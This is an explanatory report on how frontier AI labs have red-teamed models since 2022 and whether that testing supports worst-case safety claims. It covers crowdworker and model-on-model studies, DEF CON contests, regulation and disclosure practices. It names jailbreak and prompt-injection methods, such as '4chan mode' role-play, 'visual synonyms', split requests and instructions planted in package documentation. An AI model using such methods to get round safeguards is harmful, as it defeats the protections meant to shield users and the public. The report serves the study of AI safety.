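# Red-teaming at frontier AI labs since 2022, and whether it supports worst-case claims

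## What red-teaming is and the question asked of it

Red-teaming, as AI companies use the word, means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might coax a chatbot into giving advice it should withhold, hide a hostile instruction in a document that the chatbot will read, or look for gaps in the filters around it. Sometimes another AI model makes these attempts. Red-teamers report what worked, and the company decides what to fix. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier labs, red-team their systems before release and often continue afterwards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has brought in outside experts for this since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2024).

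Labs organise red-teaming in campaigns, each a single round with a set target, scope, team and time limit. At OpenAI, staff first choose testers to suit their questions about the model and their threat model, which describes who might attack, with what skill, access and resources, and to what end. They then decide which version of the model the testers will get, and supply an interface and instructions. At the end, they sort the results and turn some of them into automatic tests that they can rerun on later models. Red-teamers working on GPT-4o's speech feature noticed a new kind of fault, in which the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. Those working on DALL-E already knew what they were looking for, and found that "visual synonyms" (descriptions of things that look like the forbidden thing) got sexually explicit images past the existing defences.

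The name comes from war-gaming. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game, Kriegsspiel, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, with a red team playing the Soviet Union, and then to the National Security Agency, whose red teams probed classified computer systems in the 1980s. In computer security, the red team and the host organisation agree on rules of engagement before a test, which fix the scope, the threat model and the legal limits. The team then imitates the goals, resources and habits of a particular kind of attacker. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats this imitation as the defining feature of red-teaming. It makes it fairly clear what a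 result means, namely that an attacker of that kind, with those resources, did or did not get in.

### Red-teaming and its neighbours

People use "red-teaming" loosely for several kinds of test, which we can tell apart by considering one harm. Suppose a lab worries that someone will ask a chatbot to write ransomware, a program that locks a company's files until the company pays.

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Testers might send 500 requests for malicious code and report that the model refused 98 per cent of them. That figure is easy to reproduce and compare between models, but it gives little information about how the model would respond to someone who has seen requests fail and words a new one differently.

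A capability evaluation is about whether the model could write working ransomware at all if nothing held it back. The testers therefore often use a version without safeguards, and they report how many tasks it completes. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released a single model under two names in September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser ones, for vetted customers. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the company picks Mythos 5.1 where it wants to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 where it wants to know what an ordinary user would meet. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports the tests and safeguards of a released model.)

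A red-teamer's work starts when the model refuses a request. If it refuses to write ransomware, for example, she might call the request a classroom exercise, split the program into innocent-looking parts, switch language or claim to have authorisation. She bases each attempt on how the last one failed. Her report lists the methods that worked, with the conversations attached and some judgement of how bad the output was. It need not include a success rate, which would be hard to interpret because she chose her attempts in order to succeed.

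People most often confuse red-teaming with capability evaluation. The line between them is "particularly unclear", and many people use the terms interchangeably, according to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which grew out of a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The confusion matters for safety claims because a model that cannot write ransomware is harmless in this respect until a more capable model replaces it, while one that can but refuses is harmless until somebody finds a way round the refusal.

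Penetration testers would try to break into the computers behind the chat window rather than test the model through it. If they could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, they could run it elsewhere and ask for ransomware with no filter to block the request. They would report how they got in and what to repair.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for weaknesses they find, and in practice it is often red-teaming under a different contract. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes one aimed at biological weapons. Approved hackers get a free account and eight harmful questions about biology that the company's filters should block, and the company pays up to $45,000 for a new method that works across them. An average of more than 100 hackers a month had been active since May 2025. The payments encourage hackers to look for general methods,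 and nobody earns anything for finding a harm outside the eight questions.

An auditor checks a company's conduct against a standard and reports whether the company conforms. She might check whether a written rule covers malicious code, whether the promised tests took place, and whether anyone fixed the problems they found, all without ever asking the model for ransomware. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) repeat an older warning from security work that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who mistake it for one may share less about the weaknesses they know about.

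Labs run several of these side by side. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, lists automated evaluations, uplift trials (experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task), expert red-teaming by third parties and third-party assessments as separate sources of evidence. But *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice in organisations, describes the boundaries between red-teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred. So when a company says it has red-teamed a model, readers can't tell from that word alone which of these things it did.

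### What there is to attack

Customers always use a model as part of a larger system. Ahmad and colleagues define the model as the trained algorithm, and the system as the model plus software, data, interfaces and other components. Safeguards, the layers meant to stop misuse, are built into both the model and the components around it.

Developers first train the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for ransomware. These refusals are weak on their own. Anthropic writes that many highly effective and widely known methods get around them in most of today's models. The next layer is classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block the exchange when it looks like part of a prohibited project. Over a longer period, the company also monitors accounts and suspends customers who keep asking for ransomware. Labs differ in how much they rely on each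 layer. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic has de-emphasised its after-the-fact monitoring, which it had not found "actionable enough to prioritize", and relies more on classifiers. It also exempts some vetted customers from the classifiers altogether.

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work once, for one question. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". The threat model in Anthropic's risk report shows why labs care so much about universality. The attacker is a non-expert who spends months trying to build a biological weapon and would need dozens of correct, detailed answers over several weeks. A jailbreak that produces only one answer, or that makes the model error-prone, would not help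 this person much. Anthropic therefore gives priority to jailbreaks that work across questions and leave the model's abilities intact. It acknowledges that it is not confident about whether a single good session could be enough to do real damage, and that it would be less confident in its protections if so.

That threat model does not apply to ransomware, because a competent programmer who is stuck on one step may need only one answer. How serious a jailbreak is depends on the threat model, so a red-teaming result is hard to interpret without one.

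In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the attacker plants instructions in material that the model processes for an innocent user, such as a web page, an email or the output of a software tool. For example, a user might ask an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer) to install a package whose documentation includes an instruction to install malware too. A safeguard that looks for ill-intentioned users would miss this attack because the user's request is harmless. Anthropic tests for prompt injection separately in coding, general computer use and web browsing.

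The safeguards a red-teamer can attack depend on which version of the model the lab gives her. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it may behave differently from the product. A late version may include refusals and classifiers but lack the monitoring and account suspensions that a real customer would face. Ahmad and colleagues note that only the released product fully represents the protections in force, but that by the time it can be tested, the public has access too.

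### The complaint about prompts

Most public accounts of AI red-teaming describe people typing prompts into a chatbot. CSET objected to this usage in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), an article written after a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in which entrants tried to talk eight language models into behaving badly. The article argues that trying prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to what security professionals call red-teaming, which aims to simulate a real attack on a system. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that at the next year's conference, the vast majority of conversations used the term to mean "prompt-based adversarial testing" and treated attacks on the software around a model as a different kind of evaluation.

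The narrow usage leaves out many AI systems that take no written prompts, as well as several kinds of attack. Attackers can steal the model and run it without its developer's controls, or extract private data through a connected service. They can also poison the training data, or plant a backdoor so that the model behaves normally until a chosen word appears. Some of these omissions matter for the safeguards described above. Anthropic pays vendors to search the dark web for leaked access keys, especially those of customers it has exempted from its classifiers. Someone who bought such a key would not need to jailbreak the classifiers, and a red-teamer at a chat window would never find that route.

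Some evidence on the size of the gap comes from Sinha and colleagues, who draw on a review of 99 publications about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages that security teams treat as standard, such as agreeing the terms of the engagement or scanning for weak points, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported attacking an AI component. These counts cover only published papers, and labs do not publish everything they do. Google and NVIDIA have described red-teaming that goes well beyond prompts, including attempts to copy a model or plant a backdoor. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, defines the practice as covering data, infrastructure and applications as well as outputs. The complaint fits the research literature and the public contests better than it fits every company's stated practice.

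Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become part of cybersecurity, because real attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it goes through the model. They also report the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They themselves acknowledge that engineers can often repair an ordinary software flaw with a small code change, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. A company may therefore block the specific attack a red-teamer found and still be vulnerable to others of the same kind.

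Majumdar and colleagues would widen the term further. They argue that red-teaming was always a way of questioning a plan, so it should begin with whether to build the system at all. That may be good advice for managers, but it makes red-teaming close to risk management in general. The frontier labs mostly use the term more narrowly, for attempts to make a finished or nearly finished system misbehave.

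### The question

Suppose a red-teamer spends a week asking for ransomware and gets 1,000 refusals. She has solid evidence about those 1,000 attempts, in her wording, against one version of the system. But the company must decide whether to release the system to everyone who will try to misuse it, including people who have months to spend and people with no skill who will copy a method that a stranger posted the day after release.

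*Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (Data & Society, 2023) warned against treating red-teaming as a seal of approval, since it can assess a system only on the tests that were run. CSET likewise says that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. One working jailbreak is enough to prove a weakness, while a thousand refusals are only some evidence that there isn't one. That evidence is stronger if the testers were skilled and had a reason to succeed.

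In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This statement describes the result of a search, but most readers will want to know about the model itself, especially the worst thing anyone could get it to do. How much can they learn about that from a limited search?

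## Invited experts and the DEF CON contests, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 teams at Anthropic and DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, each published a detailed account of how they had red-teamed language models. Anthropic's team paid members of the public to attack its models, and DeepMind's team had one model attack another. Both teams reported how many attempts they made, what they found and some of what they knew they had missed, so their papers are a useful starting point for examining how much a limited search can reveal.

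### Crowdworkers at Anthropic

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 people in the United States, most of them hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each attack was a short conversation in which the worker tried to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After every message, the assistant gave two possible replies and the worker picked the worse one. This gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad reply and gave Anthropic examples for training a second model to score how harmful a reply is. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

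The assistant ran on one of twelve models, and the workers did not know which. The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with four levels of protection at each size. The plain model received only one sample conversation before the worker's first message, while the prompted model received 14 featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third level, rejection sampling, had the prompted model generate 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful. For the fourth, Anthropic used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model itself so that its replies get better ratings from the scoring model.

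The RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, while size made little difference to the others. Rejection sampling gave strong protection at every size, though partly because these models tended to give evasive answers. The researchers were surprised that the 14 sample conversations hardly helped against red-teamers, since the same samples had reduced toxic output on a fixed set of test prompts. They suggest that people in a live conversation may be more adversarial than the fixed prompts.

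The finding about size is less certain than it seems because it appears in the scoring model's ratings but not in the workers' own, and Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on those ratings. People also disagreed about what counted as a success. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with the original workers was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

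Ganguli and colleagues scored each conversation by its most harmful reply, which they call "a lower bound on the overall harmlessness of the model". The bound covers only what the model wrote in that one conversation, and the headline results are averages over many conversations. These averages support average-case claims, which are about how often a system fails over a given distribution of inputs, rather than worst-case claims, which are about the most harmful outcome that any input in a stated set can produce. The distribution here was whatever these workers chose to type. The researchers point out that even the best-protected models still gave many harmful replies.

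The researchers also list gaps in their coverage, the share of possible failures that the campaign could have reached. About 50 workers produced about 80 per cent of the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earn more if they finish more tasks, so some reused a template, such as asking for an insulting word for one group after another. The researchers saw no attempts to get malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. When Anthropic's staff tried the RLHF model informally, they found that it would produce offensive text if told to enter "4chan mode", after a message board notorious for abuse. The crowdworkers' nearly 39,000 attempts included no role-play attacks of this kind.

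### A model attacks a model

Perez, Huang and colleagues had tried to replace human attackers with a language model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), published seven months earlier. The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was a chatbot built on the same model. The researchers gave Gopher the start of a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone" and let it continue until they had half a million different questions. They then put each question to the chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7 per cent.

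Only 2.3 per cent of the model-written questions were offensive, compared with 36 per cent of those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with the chatbot's offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human-written dataset. Perez and colleagues conclude that people and models find different failures and that developers should use both.

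They then tried to make the attacker more effective by using reinforcement learning to reward it for drawing offensive replies, which raised its success rate above 40 per cent. But 78 per cent of this version's questions contained the word "invisible". It had found that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well, and it asked little else. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) later criticised the method as prone to "mode collapse", in which the attacker keeps repeating a few successful patterns. In this experiment the success rate rose as the search narrowed, so a high success rate is not evidence that a search was thorough.

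Perez and colleagues also write that finding nothing would be evidence that the chatbot is at low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". They drew a conclusion of this sort about home addresses. When they had the attacker ask for them, only one reply contained anything that looked like an address, "1234 main street", so they judged the chatbot to be at low risk of giving out real ones. The same procedure had turned up phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies, which is some assurance that it could find a leak if there was one. But the conclusion covers only the questions that Gopher wrote when prompted in this way, not a determined person trying one approach after another to get a particular address.

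The researchers make no worst-case claim. They say they could not, because a developer has to defend against every attack while an attacker needs only one to succeed, and the number of possible inputs is enormous. They see some advantages for the developer, who can test without the usage limits outsiders face, look through the training data and fix failures before release.

### The experts who tested GPT-4

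Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that their crowdworkers could judge specialist material, such as whether instructions for building a bomb would work, and they proposed asking specialist organisations to red-team in such areas. OpenAI was already recruiting outside experts, having started in August 2022, the month it finished training GPT-4. More than 50 took part before the model's release in March 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They came from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare.

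The experts found it hard to do much with the raw model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. OpenAI therefore gave them an early version that followed instructions but had minimal safeguards, and later versions with safeguards still in development. It guessed which areas were riskiest, had the experts test those, and adjusted the plan after each round. In one published example, the early version answered a prompt by explaining how to make a dangerous chemical at home with basic kitchen supplies. OpenAI collected more training data on such requests, and the released version refused the same prompt.

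OpenAI used automatic tests to measure the overall effect of its safety work. GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely to answer forbidden requests than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. This is an average-case claim, and the company adds that jailbreaks still exist.

OpenAI claimed only that the expert testing gave useful insight into a new and complex model and was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". It had chosen testers with research or industry experience, typically with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and thought this probably made the testing favour risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. It was also uneasy about the term "red team" and said it was working on clearer terminology, partly "to avoid false assurances".

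The closest thing to a statement about GPT-4's limits came from a capability evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so, though OpenAI calls the evaluation preliminary.

On 19 September 2023, OpenAI announced a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of testers, and invited experts to apply, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023). Members needed no experience with AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Red Teaming Network to root out AI risks* reported that they would be paid and had to sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI would pick members to suit each project, and it told applicants that even five hours a year would be valuable, according to the copy of the call in AI Singapore's *OpenAI Red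 Teaming Network* (2024). In five hours an expert can easily find a problem that nobody at the company had thought of, but that is very little time compared with the months available to the attacker in Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons.

### How OpenAI designs a campaign

In late 2024, Ahmad and colleagues explained how OpenAI plans these campaigns. When choosing red-teamers for GPT-4, the company gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it looked more for people who knew about misinformation and bias in images. Staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts can then add others. Ideally, each area comes with a starting hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". This keeps the work focused, but it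 probably also means that campaigns find the failures staff expect sooner than others.

An early version of a model lacks the product's safeguards. It may also look less capable than it is, because models are harder to use before their later training.

When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often lets red-teamers explore as they like. In more structured campaigns, it specifies the subject, the threat model and the report format. Red-teamers with API access can write code that sends prompts automatically, while those using the ordinary product get closer to what customers will experience. OpenAI has also used special platforms where red-teamers see several replies side by side and answer set questions about them.

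Red-teamers record the prompt and the reply, the kind of harm, and how serious they think it is and why. Staff then have to decide whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy applies, whether to write one. Some examples become automatic tests. For instance, red-teamers found ways to make DALL-E 3 produce sexually explicit images, pictures of self-harm and images suited to misinformation, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. DALL-E 3 relies on a language model to turn the user's request into instructions for the image generator, so OpenAI also used GPT-4 to check whether that language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it acceptably. Such a test is easy to repeat, but OpenAI can't expect it to find much that is unrelated to the red-teamers' original prompts.

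Ahmad and colleagues say that red-teaming is not a "panacea" for risk assessment. Its results go out of date as the product changes. It is expensive, and the people who do it can suffer from thinking like attackers and reading harmful material. News of a jailbreak can help those who would misuse it. Experts who see a model early may gain an unfair head start in their own research or business. As models improve, red-teamers need to know more to judge an answer and have to work harder to get a bad one. This last problem makes campaigns hard to compare over time. If one campaign finds ten jailbreaks and another of the same size finds two in the next model, the new model may be safer, or the testers may no longer be good enough.

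OpenAI claims that external red-teaming uncovers new risks, tests safeguards, brings in expertise the company lacks and makes the results more trustworthy because outsiders took part. The claim about trust is the most open to doubt, since OpenAI selects and pays the members of its network and binds them to confidentiality. Ahmad and colleagues themselves want outside bodies to set thresholds and hold companies to account for what red-teamers find. They do not suggest that a campaign can establish an upper limit on the harm a model could do.

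### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, anyone at DEF CON could queue to red-team a leading company's model, and about 2,500 people lined up before the doors opened. AI Village, a community that meets at the conference, organised the contest with the non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a post for the White House science office where he worked, Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI provided the models, and Scale AI built the platform people used to attack them.

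Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 challenges, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, give some examples. In one, the model played a systems administrator at the company AcmeCo, and the contestant, playing an employee, had to persuade it to make her an administrator too. In another, she had to get the model to make a potentially harmful claim about its qualifications, such as that it was a licensed therapist.

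Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations and exchanged 164,208 messages with the models, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The headline rounds the message count up. These totals are large for a public event, but eight models and 21 challenges make 168 combinations, so an even spread would have given each combination only about 104 conversations, averaging about nine messages each.

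ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives the main results of the transparency report that the organisers published in 2024. Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. The judges accepted 76 per cent of attempts to elicit faulty maths, 61 per cent for false geography and 45 per cent for legal misinformation. Contestants found it much harder to trick the chatbots into breaking their own rules, although the chatbots were poor at protecting sensitive information.

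Contestants were trying to cause errors and chose which attempts to submit, about one for every six conversations, so the 76 per cent figure for maths does not show how often the chatbots got maths wrong in general. The percentages are more useful as a rough guide to what people find in less than an hour, which was mostly factual errors. These are common and easy to recognise. The contest offers much less evidence about rule-breaking, because 50 minutes may have been too short for the methods that would have worked.

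Neither Humane Intelligence nor AI Village claimed that their contest had found the worst that the eight models could do. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that researchers at Humane Intelligence said public red-teaming was no catch-all or substitute for other measures. The contest had also covered only text. AI Village went further in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, its invitation to the next contest. It wrote that red-teaming that collects single examples "can tell you where to look" but is not a proper evaluation of how a model performs.

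### DEF CON 2024

Public contests have since become much larger. In one that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, entrants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in a month. The DEF CON contest of August 2024 was smaller, with 495 participants, but it required more of them. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for the best single submission, explains that the aim was to find major flaws in a language model rather than one-off tricks, such as asking for bomb-making instructions as a bedtime story.

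*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest from the judges' perspective. The target was OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests and replies for harm. The organisers had written a model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs, and had deliberately made its claims too ambitious. It presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and WildGuard as a way to block harmful uses. At the opening, the organisers jokingly told a packed room that the hackers would find no flaws.

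A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's "defined intent and scope". A winning report had to give enough evidence of the behaviour and show that it mattered and contradicted the model card. Software logged every prompt and reply, which stopped contestants from showing only their successful attempts. Over two days they submitted 200 reports, and the judges paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

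Most reports failed at the first stage of review, typically because the contestant had found a single prompt that got a harmful answer and the judges wanted evidence of a systematic failure. The judges reasoned that one bad answer might be a sign of a general weakness or just an unlucky sample, since the model's answers vary. To keep people interested, they added a $50 prize for good single prompts alongside the $500 prize for systematic flaws. Contestants then submitted jailbreaks in bulk. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required contestants who submitted them to demonstrate a more general failure.

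One security engineer had been collecting $50 prizes for jailbreaks and was annoyed by the change. After several talks with the judges, he learned to document ways of reliably getting past WildGuard, and he won $2,350 in total, including a bonus for the best body of work. A policy researcher instead read the model card and noticed that its broad claims could cover legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up, and the judges changed the card to rule out that use.

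The judges also found a fault in their own set-up. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software sent it to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking it. OLMo did not always follow that instruction, so jailbreaks were easier than the judges had expected. The reports therefore described one way of connecting the two models, and connecting them differently might give different results.

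McGregor and colleagues wanted to learn how companies should handle flaw reports, and they assume that every language model has flaws. Their rule about jailbreaks suits that purpose. If the model card had said that no prompt could get harmful content past WildGuard, one jailbreak would have disproved it. But the judges treated isolated jailbreaks as an expected failing of a probabilistic system, and looked for cases where OLMo behaved worse in general than its card implied. In effect, they were testing average-case claims. A contestant who found just one prompt that jailbroke OLMo would have earned at most $50 on the first day and nothing on the second, though that prompt could be enough to disprove a worst-case claim.

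## Red-teaming as a routine step before release, 2023 to 2026

Three weeks before the DEF CON contest of August 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House "internal and external red-teaming" of their models for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, including biological and cyber attacks. The promise covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, and nobody could enforce it. Over the next three years, governments wrote parts of it into law, withdrew some of that law and set up their own testing institutes.

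### From a promise to a legal duty

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The flaws could include discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse, so the definition was much broader than the one security professionals have in mind, which is imitating an attacker. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to report its red-teaming results to the government, following guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The order did not specify what result would be good enough. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

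At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, this time including Elon Musk's xAI, promised to red-team their frontier models for severe threats and to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. A safety framework describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it would then need. Anthropic had already published one in September 2023, and OpenAI in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025, when xAI also published a draft.

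In its first framework, Anthropic promised not only to test its models but also not to release one above a certain level of danger if world-class red-teamers could show a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. Release then depends on the red-teamers not finding such a risk, so it matters a great deal how hard they look. OpenAI uses red-teaming results in a similar way. Before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, staff wrote an internal report on the model's safeguards, and a committee called the Safety Advisory Group relied on it when recommending whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains a public summary of the report, which omits details that might help attackers.

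Governments also began testing models. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. In May 2025, UK AISI began red-teaming the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI describes as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations. They found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round up to the launch.

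Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

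For the first year the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

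In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit the European and Californian rules, and kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the newer one depends on legal thresholds for computing power. A lab can therefore satisfy a regulator under one definition and decide on a release under another.

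Neither Biden's order nor Article 55 set a minimum number of testers or hours, or a level of resistance that a model had to reach. Both made red-teaming harder to skip, but a lab that complied may have spent a week or a year on it. Outsiders need details of the campaign to judge how thorough it was.

### What the labs disclose

Meta reported the largest number of participants in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of exercises involving more than 350 employees, contractors and outside vendors. Over several rounds on the smallest model, the number of prompts that drew a bad reply fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour, so a red-teamer still succeeded about once every two hours at the end. Unlike a plain count of jailbreaks, this rate takes effort into account. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (2023) reports more than 150 hours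 of work with biosecurity experts over six months, through an interface without the monitoring that ordinary customers faced.

By 2025, some labs were reporting thousands of hours of red-teaming. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) gives more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, or about 22 hours each. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the company's filters. Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) gives no such totals. Outside groups had access to a preview version for "a number of weeks" but did not test the final version.

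According to OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, four private organisations began testing the safeguards on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month. They used a connection that behaved like the product but also showed them the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. This let them look for weak points much more systematically than real attackers, who see neither. OpenAI prefers organisations that have worked on several launches because they already know its rules and safeguards, so they get more done in each hour. However, they may also keep using the methods they know.

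The best-documented outside test from late 2026 is by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates when SecureBio received and tested each version of OpenAI's November model. Less is public about the other labs. A November comparison of their methods in Business Standard describes automated tests and manual red-teaming by specialist teams at Google DeepMind, but gives no numbers.

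In the table, "undisclosed" means the lab's or tester's main account of a campaign leaves the detail out. "Not known" means there is no known public account.

| Lab and campaign | People | Hours | Access | Time window | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: GPT-4 | More than 50 experts | Undisclosed | Early versions with minimal safeguards, then later ones | August 2022 to release in March 2023 | Yes |
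| OpenAI, 2025: GPT-5 | More than 400 | More than 9,000 | Several versions, including the final product | Undisclosed | Yes, including UK AISI |
| OpenAI, July 2026: GPT-5.6 | Four private organisations; headcount undisclosed | Undisclosed for people | Product-like connection, with a view of the monitor and classifiers | More than a month from 3 June | Yes, including UK AISI |
| OpenAI, November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's part | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Versions with all, some or none of the biological safeguards | 26 October to 13 November | Yes |
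| Anthropic, 2023: biological risks | Undisclosed | More than 150 | Special interface without monitoring | Six months | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025: prototype classifiers | 183 | More than 3,000 (estimate) | Chat only | Two months | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026: biology bug bounty (February figures) | More than 100 a month on average | Not known | Free account, eight set questions | Open since May 2025 | Yes |
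| Google DeepMind, 2023: Gemini 1.0 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not known | Undisclosed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Preview version, without a view of its internals | "A number of weeks" | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, late 2026: Gemini | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Meta, 2023: Llama 2 | More than 350 | Undisclosed | Successive versions | Undisclosed | Yes, with employees |
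| Meta, 2025: Llama 4 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Subject experts; details undisclosed |
| Meta, late 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| xAI, 2023: Grok-1 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| xAI, 2025: Grok 4 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| xAI, late 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

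The rows are hard to compare even when complete. GPT-5's 9,000 hours covered subjects from planning violent attacks to biological weapons, while Anthropic's 3,000 hours all went into one set of filters, so those filters may well have been tested more thoroughly. The totals also don't separate the hours skilled people spent pursuing a promising attack from the hours beginners spent learning the interface.

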